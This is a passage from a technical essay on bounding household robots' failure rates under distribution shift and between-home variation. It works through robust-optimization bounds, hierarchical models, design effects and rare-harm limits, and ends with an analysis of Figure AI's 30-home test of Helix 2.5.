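p* = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ max over z of (f(z) − λ · d(x, z)) ] }

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. Each home x moves to the scene z where the failure rate, minus λ times the distance from x to z, is highest. At λ = 0.19, the penalty for moving from B to C equals the increase in failure rate, and the penalty for any other move exceeds the increase. The formula then gives 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.75% = 1.70%.

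If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, no move can add more than L per unit, and

p* ≤ p(P) + L · ρ

This is the smoothness condition from the coverage discussion, applied to the failure rate instead of the safety score. In the example, L is 0.19 and the simple formula is exact.

The bound depends on the distances, which the tester chose. If B and C were half a unit apart, the same radius would allow 10% of homes to move between them, and the bound would be 2.65%. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified distance among the choices that can make such methods fail.

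### Comparing the four sets

The last column of the table below is for a tester who knows the overall failure rate of 0.75% but not how it varies by type of home.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case shares of A, B and C | Bound from the rates of the three types | Bound from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's shares only | 70%, 28%, 2% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 65%, 28%, 7% | 1.75% | 5.75% |
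| Ratio cap, 2 | 40%, 56%, 4% | 1.40% | 1.50% |
| KL divergence, 0.05 | 64.6%, 27.6%, 7.8% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Wasserstein, 0.05 | 70%, 23%, 7% | 1.70% | needs a value for L |
| Every distribution | 0%, 0%, 100% | 20% | 100% |

If a tester knows only the overall failure rate, the robot might always fail in 0.75% of scenes and never fail elsewhere. Shifting 5% of homes into those scenes would raise the failure rate by five points, so the total variation bound is 5.75%. Testing each type of home separately rules out this case, because the robot fails only 20% of the time even in type C homes, and lowers the bound to 1.75%. It lowers the ratio cap's bound much less, because that bound can never exceed κ times the overall rate.

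The three radii are all 0.05, but they are in different units. The KL radius is an average logarithm, the Wasserstein radius is a share of homes multiplied by a distance, and the third radius is just a share of homes. The table therefore does not show that KL sets are more cautious than Wasserstein sets.

It is better to choose a set by the kind of error the tester expects. *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes Wasserstein sets as protection against errors in the outcomes themselves, and divergence sets as protection against errors in how likely the outcomes are. If the pilot found the right types of home but in the wrong proportions, a ratio cap or a KL set fits. If customers' homes are all slightly dimmer or more cluttered than the pilot's, a Wasserstein set fits better. The sets also differ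 in how they treat scenes that were absent from the pilot. A ratio cap and a KL set give these scenes no weight, while the other two can include them.

It also helps to check whether the worst-case distribution is plausible. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares worst-case distributions of demand for a product. The worst case under one divergence, Burg entropy, split into disconnected pieces, while the one under Wasserstein distance looked more realistic. For homes, the tester can look at the worst-case share of each type and ask whether a real population could have that mix. A customer base with 7% type C homes is easy to imagine, but if one where type B has doubled to 56% seems less plausible, the tester could cap type B separately.

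### Adding sampling error

The calculations so far have treated both f and P as known, but a tester has only estimates of them from a limited number of trials and homes.

The simplest way to combine sampling error with a shift comes from Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. Their tester runs n trials in a simulator, counts k failures, and assumes that the real failure rate is at most α higher than the simulated one. The bound is

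max { q : Bin(k; n, q − α) ≥ δ }

where Bin(k; n, q) is the chance of k or fewer failures in n trials at failure rate q, and δ is the accepted chance of error. This is just the Clopper–Pearson bound plus α. The confidence level stays the same because only one of the two steps involves chance:

1. The simulated failure rate is at most the Clopper–Pearson bound in at least 95% of tests.
2. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus α, by assumption.
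3. The real rate is therefore at most the Clopper–Pearson bound plus α in at least 95% of tests.

For 400 trials without a failure and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.75% + 5% = 5.75%. A total variation radius of 0.05 justifies this α, because a robot's failure rate can differ by at most 0.05 between two distributions within that distance of each other.

The paper also gives formulas for the bound's actual confidence if the tester leaves α out. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time in the test and 15% of the time in homes. After 100 trials, a nominal 95% bound covers the 15% rate only 68% of the time. After 1,000 trials, it does so less than 1% of the time, because the bound gets closer to the 10% test rate as trials are added. Lambros and Melo find the same problem in economics, where a bound estimated on one population can be systematically too optimistic for another.

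A tester who has results for each type of home can compute a tighter bound than the one from adding a flat five percentage points. The importance-sampling example had 3,000 trials, 1,000 in each of three types of home, with 1, 10 and 200 failures respectively.

1. Compute an upper bound for each type, allowing each one a third of the 5% chance of error. The bounds are 0.60%, 1.91% and 22.8%, and all three hold together in at least 95% of tests.
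2. Average them with the pilot's shares, which gives 1.41%.
3. Add the total variation shift, 0.05 × (22.8% − 0.60%) = 1.11 points, for a total of about 2.5%.

Sampling error in f has raised the bound from 1.75% to 2.5%. The pilot's shares are estimates too. If the pilot covered 50 homes, type C's share could be as high as 10.6%, the top of its binomial interval. Adding the five-point shift makes 15.6%. Charging every other home at type B's upper bound, to be safe, gives

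0.156 × 22.8% + 0.844 × 1.91% = 5.2%

The first set of bounds fails in at most 5% of cases and the limit on type C's share in at most 2.5%, so the combined bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence. Most of the increase from 2.5% to 5.2% comes from the small pilot. Even an unlimited number of trials in each type would lower the bound only to 4.0%, so a manufacturer in this position should visit more homes before it runs more trials.

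Widening a KL set doesn't always cover sampling error in P. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that KL sets around a sample typically fail to contain the true distribution. With a continuous quantity such as brightness, the sample gives weight only to the exact values observed, and a KL set of any radius excludes every distribution that gives weight to other values. Grouping homes into a few types avoids this, as long as every type appears in the sample.

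A manufacturer that tests several versions of a policy and reports the best one needs a further correction. If it tests ten versions and computes a 95% bound for each, the confidence level of the lowest bound can be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager restore 95% confidence by computing each bound at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5%. For a failure bound of 0.75%, the chosen version then needs about 700 trials without a failure, compared with 400 if only one version were tested.

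### Reusing the same trials for many distributions

None of these bounds requires new trials for each Q. The importance weights Q(x)/q(x) from the first section work for any Q, and q, the distribution the tester drew from, is known. With 1,000 trials in each type, every q(x) is one third, so the weight is three times the type's share under Q:

| Distribution Q | Weights for A, B and C | Weighted failures | Estimate |
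|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for total variation | 1.95, 0.84, 0.21 | 1.95 + 8.4 + 42 = 52.35 | 1.75% |
| Worst case for the ratio cap | 1.20, 1.68, 0.12 | 1.2 + 16.8 + 24 = 42 | 1.40% |
| Worst case for Wasserstein | 2.10, 0.69, 0.21 | 2.1 + 6.9 + 42 = 51 | 1.70% |

A regulator who disagrees with the share of each type of home in the manufacturer's pilot can substitute other shares and recompute the estimate from the same test records. This works only if the manufacturer publishes the results and number of trials for each type of home.

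A separate 95% interval for each Q does not give 95% confidence for the Q that turns out worst, because it may look worst partly by chance. Bounding the three types' rates first, as in the numbered steps above, avoids this problem. If those three bounds hold, their weighted average is a valid bound for every Q at once.

If the tester had divided the 3,000 trials according to the pilot's shares, only 60 would have been in type C homes, and the standard error of the total variation estimate would have been 0.38 points instead of 0.14. A test meant for worst-case bounds should run more trials in the types of homes where the robot fails often, because the worst-case distributions give those types more weight.

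### What robot studies assume about the shift

The papers that apply these methods to robots differ mainly in what they allow to change between the test and real use.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager assume that the failure rate rises by at most α, whatever the cause. They checked the bound on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that fails if its body leaves a set height range. They varied the spread of its starting positions and computed bounds with α at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. For each spread, they estimated the true failure rate from 10,000 simulations and generated the bound 1,000 times. Whenever the true rate had risen by no more than α, the bound held at least as often as its stated confidence level. The experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't provide a value of α for a kitchen, and the researchers acknowledge that specifying α may be hard.

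The later work on policies that imitate human demonstrations shows how hard this is. In that study, Vincent and colleagues made no assumption about the shift and tested directly in the changed settings. In simulation, they recoloured objects and backgrounds for five manipulation policies. The policies for picking up a can and placing a square nut did much worse after the changes, while those for lifting a cube, hanging a tool and passing an object between arms were little affected, and they write that the reason isn't clear. In their ice-pouring test, performance dropped when a second red object was in view. To cover that drop, α would have to be about 0.68, more than four times the largest value in the Ant experiment. The settings with and without that object have no scenes in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and no finite ratio cap or KL radius would cover the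 shift.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, limit the change in the environments instead of the outcome. Their method trains a policy and bounds its failure rate at the same time. It chooses a probability distribution over policies, and the bound becomes looser the further this distribution moves from one fixed before training. An earlier version from 2018 assumed that the training and test environments come from the same distribution. The 2020 version adds sets based on f-divergences, a family that includes KL, and nests the two sources of error. Write a for the average failure rate in N training environments, c for the true rate over the training distribution, and c′ for the rate over the new one. The final bound is the largest c′ that satisfies

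KL(a‖c) ≤ [KL(chosen policies‖initial policies) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

KL(c′‖c) ≤ B

where KL between two rates means the divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with those probabilities. The first line covers sampling error and the second covers the shift. The second line uses only the overall rate, as in the last column of the earlier table, where it turned 0.75% into 4.8%.

They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive between cylinders with radii from 0.1 to 1.1 metres without hitting any. The training distribution favoured thin cylinders, and the new one made all radii equally likely. The KL divergence between the two was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the robust bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, and the actual rate in 100,000 new environments was about 8.2%. The standard method, which assumes the distribution doesn't change, gave a bound of 7.0% for the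 training distribution. That bound doesn't apply to the new distribution, where even policies trained on it collided about 8% of the time.

More data lowers the robust bound only up to a point. The bound was 27.6% with 500 training environments and 18.5% with 10,000. The standard policies collided in about 5.5% of training environments, and even if that rate were known exactly, a radius of 0.0819 would give a bound of about 17%. The bound stays above 8.2% partly because it covers every distribution within the radius, including much worse ones than the one they tested. The radius was exact because they had written both distributions as formulas, which nobody can do for homes.

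Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that in the earlier approach the penalty for a shift is a constant that doesn't depend on the controller. They use a Wasserstein set, so the bound becomes

average training cost + L · ρ + sampling term

Here L measures how sensitive the controller's cost is to disturbances, and ρ limits how far the disturbances may move. Training can lower the bound by choosing a less sensitive controller. The cost is a weighted measure of position error, speed and effort, so the bound isn't a failure rate.

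Their only test is a small simulation in which the controller pushes an object along a line for ten steps. They set the radius ρ to 0.08, nearly as large as a typical disturbance in the training data, and then shifted the mean of the disturbances within that radius. The bound without the L · ρ term was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost under the shifted disturbances.

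The method works because a linear system has an explicit formula for L. A VLA in a kitchen has none, so a tester would have to estimate L from trials. The ice-pouring results suggest L could be very large.

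## Modelling each home as its own distribution

Every bound in the previous section needs a radius, and none of the robot studies measured one for homes. Testing a robot in many homes gives direct evidence of how much its failure rate varies between them. The tester treats each home as a small distribution of scenes, and treats the homes themselves as draws from a population. This is a hierarchical model, and it has two levels:

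1. Home h has its own failure rate p_h, which is the average of f(x) over the scenes that occur in that home. The rates of different homes come from a population distribution G.
2. Each trial in home h fails with probability p_h, independently of the other trials there.

The average failure rate over all homes is the mean of G, written μ. It equals p(P) if every household uses the robot equally often and the trials in each home resemble what the household asks for. In the A/B/C example, G takes only three values, one for each type of home.

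### Measuring how much homes differ

Score a failed trial as 1 and a successful one as 0. The variance of the score, for a random trial in a random home, is μ(1 − μ), and it has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p_h) + E[p_h(1 − p_h)]

The left-hand term of the sum comes from differences between homes, and the other from chance within a home. The intraclass correlation is the share due to differences between homes:

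ρ = Var(p_h) / [μ(1 − μ)]

ρ is also the correlation between two trials in the same home. It is 0 when all homes have the same failure rate, and 1 when the robot always fails in some homes and never fails in the rest. In the A/B/C example, the standard deviation of p_h is 2.8 percentage points and ρ is about 0.10.

Starting scenes within one lab can differ in the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting scenes. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the scenes and mostly failed from a fourth, so the testers learned little about a scene after the first run or two.

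To fit the model, the tester usually chooses a shape for G. The beta-binomial model uses a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has mean a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). It is easy to calculate with, but it doesn't account for differences between tasks, so it suits tests that repeat the same mix of tasks in every home.

The logistic model adds effects for tasks and homes on the log-odds scale:

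ln[p_ht / (1 − p_ht)] = α + β_t + u_h + v_ht

Here β_t is the difficulty of task t, u_h is the difficulty of home h, and v_ht allows a particular task to be unusually hard in a particular home. The home effects u_h follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.6, a home one standard deviation harder than typical has 1.8 times the odds of failure.

*A Bayesian hierarchical push-forward method for cluster Randomized Controlled Trial power calculations* (2026), which concerns trials in humanitarian settings, approximates the intraclass correlation in such a model as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), or 0.10 for σ = 0.6. This correlation is on the log-odds scale, but the correlation between actual failures depends on how common they are. With the same σ, it is about 0.08 when the robot fails half the time and about 0.004 when it fails 1% of the time, so a value of ρ from an ordinary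 task test can't be reused for rare harm.

### Why more trials in one home soon stop helping

If a tester runs m trials in each of H homes, the variance of the overall failure rate is

μ(1 − μ) / (H · m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance compared with independent trials. Designers of medical and educational studies use the same formula when they assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of ρ between 0.01 and 0.10 for teaching sites. At ρ = 0.05, a study with groups of 20 needs nearly twice as many people as one with independent participants.

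Suppose a robot attempts 14 tasks in each of 30 randomly chosen homes and succeeds in 237 of the 420 trials, or 56.4%. This invented rate is close to the 56% from Figure AI's test. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3, so the 420 trials carry as much information about the average as 183 independent ones. The table covers other numbers of trials in the same 30 homes.

| Trials per home | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | 95% margin on the average |
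|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | ±17.7 points |
| 5 | 150 | 107 | ±9.4 points |
| 14 | 420 | 183 | ±7.2 points |
| 50 | 1,500 | 254 | ±6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 | ±5.6 points |

However many trials the tester runs in one home, they count for at most 1/ρ = 10 independent trials. With enough trials in each home, the tester knows the rate in each of the 30 homes almost exactly, and the remaining error comes from having only 30 homes. Spreading the original 420 trials over 60 homes, seven in each, would give a margin of ±6.0 points. Getting the same margin from 30 homes would take 63 trials per home, or 1,890 in total.

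Adding a home takes more resources than adding a trial. If setting up in a home takes as many resources as c trials, running about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) trials per home gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. With c = 20 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 13 trials.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for scenes and shows its effect on physical robots. Two robots, Spot and Stretch 3, opened doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves in two labs. The study ran 568 trials, but each robot faced only six to eight shelf arrangements per type of task. In three small subsets of arrangements, Spot opened 65.0%, 87.5% and 100% of drawers, while Stretch opened between 51.3% and 70.7%. A tester who compared Spot's worst subset with Stretch's best would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

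Across all arrangements, Spot opened 87.9% of drawers and Stretch opened 63.5%, a difference of 24.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 4.2 to 44.6 points, because it is based on the number of arrangements. Treating the 376 drawer trials as independent would have given an interval of roughly 16 to 33 points.

The same study suggests testing both robots in the same scenes, so that comparing them takes fewer scenes. If a scene is equally hard for both robots, its difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. The researchers calculate that sharing half the arrangements would have lowered the smallest detectable difference for drawers from 23.2 to 18.3 points. Difficulty cancels only partly if a home that is hard for one robot is easy for another. *RoboArena* (2025), a system for comparing robot policies across institutions, allows for this by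 giving each policy its own adjustment within each category of difficulty.

### Counting trials or counting blocks

Many robot papers ignore the design effect. In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) treat each trial as an independent draw with the same chance of success. They pool trials from different tasks for overall results, though they acknowledge that these aren't strictly independent draws from one distribution. In one simulated benchmark, their robot attempted nine tasks 100 times each and succeeded in 72.8% of trials, with success rates for individual tasks ranging from 6% to 100%.

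The margin of error on the 72.8% from those 900 trials depends on what the figure is meant to describe. If it describes only these nine tasks, the margin is about ±1.7 points, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. If the nine tasks stand for a wider population of similar tasks, the margin is about ±29 points. Pooling the trials gives about ±2.9 points, which is right for neither claim. The same choice arises with homes, and a buyer nearly always needs the wider claim, because the buyer's home wasn't in the test.

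Other papers resample by block. The tester draws whole homes (or scenes or videos) at random with replacement, keeps all the trials from each, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these success rates forms the interval. Trials from the same home stay together, so the interval reflects their correlation.

Kim, Yeom and colleagues did this in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), using 420 trials on a physical arm. They ran five policies three times each in 28 blocks, where each block had one instruction and one layout. On unfamiliar layouts of a task that involved opening a pot, their best policy succeeded in 64% of 33 trials. Resampling blocks gives an interval of 42% to 82%, while treating the trials as independent would give about 47% to 80%. All the layouts were on one workbench, so even the wider interval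 covers only new layouts on that bench.

Each resampled block has to be large enough to keep dependent trials together. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates 27,000 trials from 704 videos, and resamples whole videos because trials from the same video share a scene, lighting and actor. *ChunkTrust* (2026) reports one interval from resampling tasks and another from resampling matched pairs of trials, and notes that the two intervals describe different populations.

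Resampling works badly with very few blocks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) had four robot trajectories in some comparisons, which allow only 256 resamples, so it added exact tests. Resampling also fails for rare harm. If no home in the test had a harmful failure, no resample has one either, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A test in a single home or lab has only one block, so its results cannot be used to estimate ρ or to tell whether the next home will be similar.

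### The average, a new home and a tested home

A manufacturer that reports "56.4%, with an interval of 49% to 64%" has described the average over homes. A reader could easily take the interval as the range to expect at home, which is much wider. Suppose that after the 30-home test the robot visits another home and succeeds in 4 of 14 trials there. The invented case then gives four separate numbers:

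| Quantity | Success rate | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all homes | 56.4% | Becomes more accurate |
| 95% interval for that average | 49% to 64% | Narrows towards zero width as homes are added |
| 95% predicted range for a new home | 23% to 89% | Narrows to about ±31 points and no further |
| Rate in the home with 4 successes in 14 | 39%, with a 95% range of 21% to 60% | Narrows with more trials in that home |

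Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, make these distinctions for medical studies, where each study has its own true treatment effect. They call reporting only the mean highly misleading. To show why, they constructed 80 studies whose results vary widely but have exactly the same average and standard error as eight real trials that agree with one another.

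Their formula for the predicted range is

estimated mean ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation between homes, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 for 30 homes. In the invented case, τ is 15.7 points and SE is 3.7 points, so the range is 56.4 ± 33 points. More homes would reduce SE, but τ is a fact about the robot and the homes, and no amount of testing reduces it.

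Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of new units only on average over many repetitions of the whole study, so a single interval may cover more or less. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects, but others covered far fewer. A manufacturer that has tested five homes can't tell which kind of interval it has.

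The formula also assumes that home-level rates follow a normal distribution, which describes rare failures poorly. In the A/B/C example, even with G known exactly, a normal range would be 0.75% ± 5.4 points, or −4.7% to 6.2%. The lower end is impossible, and the range leaves out every type C home. A 95% range is allowed to omit 2% of homes, so the worst-served homes need a separate statement.

### Partial pooling

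The robot succeeded in 4 of 14 trials in the additional home, a raw success rate of 29%. Fourteen trials is a small sample, and the robot usually does better elsewhere, so bad luck probably explains some of the low rate. Using 56.4% instead would ignore the home's own results, whereas partial pooling combines the two rates.

In the beta-binomial model, the population counts as 1/ρ − 1 earlier trials at the average rate. With ρ = 0.1, that is nine trials:

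(9 × 56.4% + 4) / (9 + 14) = 9.08 / 23 = 39%

The home's own trials get 14/23 of the weight, or 61%. After 100 trials they would get 92%, and the population average would hardly matter.

Higgins and colleagues give the same weighted average in terms of variances. The population's weight is s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the sampling variance of one home's raw rate. Among linear estimates of this kind, the weighted average has the smallest expected squared error across homes, but it can be worse than the raw rate for a particular home. If the true rate in this home is 29%, for example, pooling has moved the estimate away from it. A household that knows its home is unusual, say because it has three dogs, should compare itself with other homes with dogs, if the manufacturer has tested enough of them.

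Raw rates exaggerate the differences between homes. In the invented case, the true home-level rates have a standard deviation of 15.7 points, but the raw rates from 14 trials per home have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Even if all homes were identical, the raw rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Many of the differences in a ranking of tested homes would therefore be due to chance alone.

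The tester can subtract this noise to estimate ρ. If V is the variance of the raw rates,

ρ ≈ [V / (μ(1 − μ)) − 1/m] / (1 − 1/m)

For the invented case, this is (0.164 − 0.071)/0.929 = 0.10. With only 30 homes, the estimate is rough. A 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.04 to 0.24, assuming the raw rates are roughly normal. The pooled estimate for the additional home is 47% at the lower value and 34% at the upper value. The 21% to 60% range in the table doesn't include the uncertainty in ρ, so the full uncertainty is somewhat larger.

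The shape of G matters more when failures are rare. A beta distribution with the same mean and ρ as the A/B/C example puts about 2% of homes above a 10% failure rate, which is close to the true share. But it also implies that more than half of homes have a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, while the lowest rate in the example is 1 in 1,000. If the robot fails 3 of 14 trials in a new home, the beta model estimates a failure rate of 13.5% for that home. A model based on the three home types estimates 19.7%, because such a result almost always comes from a type C home.

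### Rare harm

Suppose that none of the 420 trials in the invented test damages anything or endangers anyone. If the trials were independent draws from all homes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/420, or 0.7%, on the rate of harm. The trials come from only 30 homes, so that bound is not valid here.

Imagine that a small share of homes has some feature, such as a glass table the cameras can't see, that makes the robot do harm in any test. If that share is b, the chance that 30 randomly chosen homes include none of them is (1 − b)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

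b = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

After harmless tests in 30 homes, up to 9.5% of all homes could still be of the bad type, at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 homes without a bad one. In the A/B/C example, where 2% of homes are type C, a sample of 30 homes has a 55% chance of containing no type C home.

Extra trials per home help only if the harm might not appear on the first trial. If harm appears during a visit to a bad home with probability d, the bound becomes 9.5%/d. With a 20% chance of harm per trial, 14 trials detect 96% of bad homes, and the bound is 9.9%. With a 1% chance per trial, 14 trials detect only 13%, and the bound is 72%. Running 100 trials in each home would lower that bound to 15%, but more trials per home can never lower it below 9.5%.

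The 9.5% upper bound also applies to the average rate of harm, μ. In any home, the chance of m harmless trials is (1 − p_h)ᵐ, which is at most 1 − p_h. The chance that all 30 homes have only harmless trials is therefore at most (1 − μ)³⁰, whatever the shape of G. The 0.7% bound from the rule of three is about right if a small risk is spread evenly over homes. If the risk is concentrated in a few homes, the true rate could be more than ten times as high, and 420 harmless trials are not enough to tell which case holds.

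### Prior assumptions when no harm has occurred

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are hundreds of failures, but it can determine the answer when there are none. The three priors below are for the share of bad homes, and each is updated with the same data from 30 homes, none of which was bad.

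| Prior for the share of bad homes | 95% upper bound after 30 good homes |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every share equally likely | 9.2% |
| Beta(½, ½): a common default | 6.2% |
| Beta(0.1, 1): probably very few | 1.9% |

Before any test, the last prior gives a 63% probability that fewer than 1% of homes are bad. A manufacturer might sincerely believe that, but then its 1.9% bound comes mostly from that belief. Higgins and colleagues warn that the choice of prior can change results substantially, even among priors meant to be uninformative.

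Estimating ρ has the same problem. If no home has had a harmful failure, the results look the same whether homes are identical or very different, so the model's ρ depends almost entirely on the prior. A report on rare harm should show the bound under several priors, or give the 9.5% bound, which doesn't use a prior.

### Conformal prediction for grouped data

Conformal prediction uses ranks instead of assuming a shape for G. Suppose the tester runs the same 14 tasks in 31 homes, and nothing distinguishes the last home from the others. Each home is then equally likely to have the most failures. If the worst of the first 30 homes had 12 failures, the chance that the last has more than 12 is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%, whatever the shape of G.

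Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extend the argument to groups with different numbers of observations. Their method suits a measured quantity better than a plain success or failure, because a prediction of "success or failure" is always correct and never useful. For the peak force with which a robot touches furniture, it works as follows:

1. Measure the peak force in every trial in K homes.
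2. Give each home a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its trials.
3. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinitely large force, which stands for the unseen home.
4. Report the force below which at least 95% of the total weight lies.

The peak force in one trial in a new home will be at or below the reported value with at least 95% probability. With fewer than 19 homes, the infinite force has more than 5% of the weight, so the method gives no finite limit. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 homes. With 30 homes, the reported value is the 98.2nd percentile of the measured forces, so the method is cautious when there are few homes.

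The 95% guarantee is an average over homes, so it would still hold if the force exceeded the limit in every trial in one home out of twenty. That home's household would be no better off than the type C household that relied on a bound from type A homes.

This version also can't use any trials already run in the new home. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its method uses half of the home's early trials to adjust the prediction towards that home, much as partial pooling does, and the other half to help set the limit. The guarantee requires that the number of trials in each home is unrelated to what the home is like. A test team that leaves early when the robot keeps breaking things would violate this condition.

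### Whether the tested homes resemble future ones

All these methods assume that the tested homes are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that reordering the homes doesn't change their joint distribution. In practice, this means that nobody could say in advance which homes the robot will fail in more often, or distinguish the tested homes from future ones by anything that affects the failure rate.

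Higgins and colleagues treat exchangeability as a judgement of similarity and see it as an advantage that this judgement doesn't require random sampling. That is reasonable for medical studies, which can't be drawn at random because researchers design them in response to earlier results. It is less reassuring when a manufacturer makes the judgement about homes it chose itself. Badithela and colleagues make the stronger assumption that test environments are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, but assuming this doesn't make it true of homes chosen for convenience.

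Volunteering alone could break exchangeability. If type C households in the A/B/C example are half as likely as others to join a test, the estimated average failure rate tends towards 0.56% instead of 0.75%. If they never join, it tends towards 0.36%. Adding more volunteers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

A tester can check for some of these problems by comparing groups within the sample, such as early and late recruits, or volunteers and people who needed persuading. The check is weak when there are few homes. In the invented case, comparing the first 15 homes with the last 15 would detect a difference of about 21 points 80% of the time, and smaller differences less often. These comparisons also cannot detect a kind of home that never joined.

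Homes also change, as the lab in the shirt-folding test did. After a household buys a darker carpet, the robot's runs there may no longer be exchangeable with those from a month earlier, and a software update can change p_h in every home at once.

The hierarchical model replaces the unknown distribution of scenes with an unknown distribution of homes, G, which the tester still can't write down. But homes can be counted and sampled from lists of addresses, whereas no list exists of all the arrangements of cups, shadows and pets. National household surveys such as the American Community Survey already collect data from homes across a country. A tester who draws addresses at random doesn't need to know the shape of G, because the random draw makes the tested homes representative of the list.

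That reply seems right to me only for homes that let the robot in.

Suppose 20% of the households on the list refuse, and the robot does no harm in 299 of those that agree. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the willing homes are bad, but all of the refusing homes could be. The bound for the whole list is then 0.8% + 20%, or about 21%. Persuading reluctant households to take part would therefore lower the bound far more than testing extra volunteers.

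The list that homes are sampled from also has to match the homes the claim is about. A random sample of addresses represents all homes, but the homes of people who buy a household robot may have larger rooms, more stairs or more clutter than average. Before the robot goes on sale, the tester can only guess who will buy it. Afterwards, the manufacturer can sample from its list of customers.

Within each home, the trials still have to resemble ordinary use. If a team visits on a weekday afternoon and sets out its own cups, its estimate of p_h may be far from the rate the household would see on a dark evening with children in the kitchen. The trials would be much closer to ordinary use if the team left the robot in each sampled home for several weeks and scored a random selection of the tasks the household gave it.

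## What tests in several homes have found

In September 2026 Figure AI rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested humanoid robots in them. The test had the many homes and repeated trials that a hierarchical model requires. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a learned controller. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that they were working in the homes "without any new training".

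### Figure's test in 30 homes

The robots had three tasks. The first was to tidy a living room by putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket. The second was to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. The third was to make a bed by bringing two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spreading the duvet flat.

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary of Figure's write-up on a Korean developer forum, gives the time limits as one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. A partly finished task counted as a failure, as did a trial that ended because a person had to step in for safety.

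Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which here means that the homes and objects were new to the robot, though Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each task, using data from other places. It kept each version fixed across all 30 homes and did not use the test results to choose between versions. It supplied new toys, towels and bedding after an AI model and then human reviewers had checked that none appeared in the task training data. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

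Figure also tested a second policy with the same design and task data but without pretraining on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour.

| Task | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

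Figure's text and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, both give the last rate as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The most reliable result is the 48-point gap between the two policies. Both ran under the same conditions, so easy homes would have helped both. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the gap would be only about 15 points.

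The 56% average is harder to interpret, partly because it weights the three tasks equally. For a household that wants toys tidied three times as often as either of the other tasks, the same results average 50%.

The rate also depends on how long each job is. If the robot had the same independent chance with every toy, a 94% success rate per toy would give 40% for a set of 14. Likewise, 89% per towel would give 62% for four towels. Figure's rival Sunday Robotics reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, each with one garment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Sunday's 99.1% is therefore more fairly compared with the 89% per towel than with the 62%, though the fabrics and test conditions still differ.

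### What the total can say about differences between homes

The reported counts are by task, not by home. Each task had 140 trials, which cannot be split equally among 30 homes. Each task could have been tried five times in each of 28 homes, or four times in some of the 30 homes and five times in the rest.

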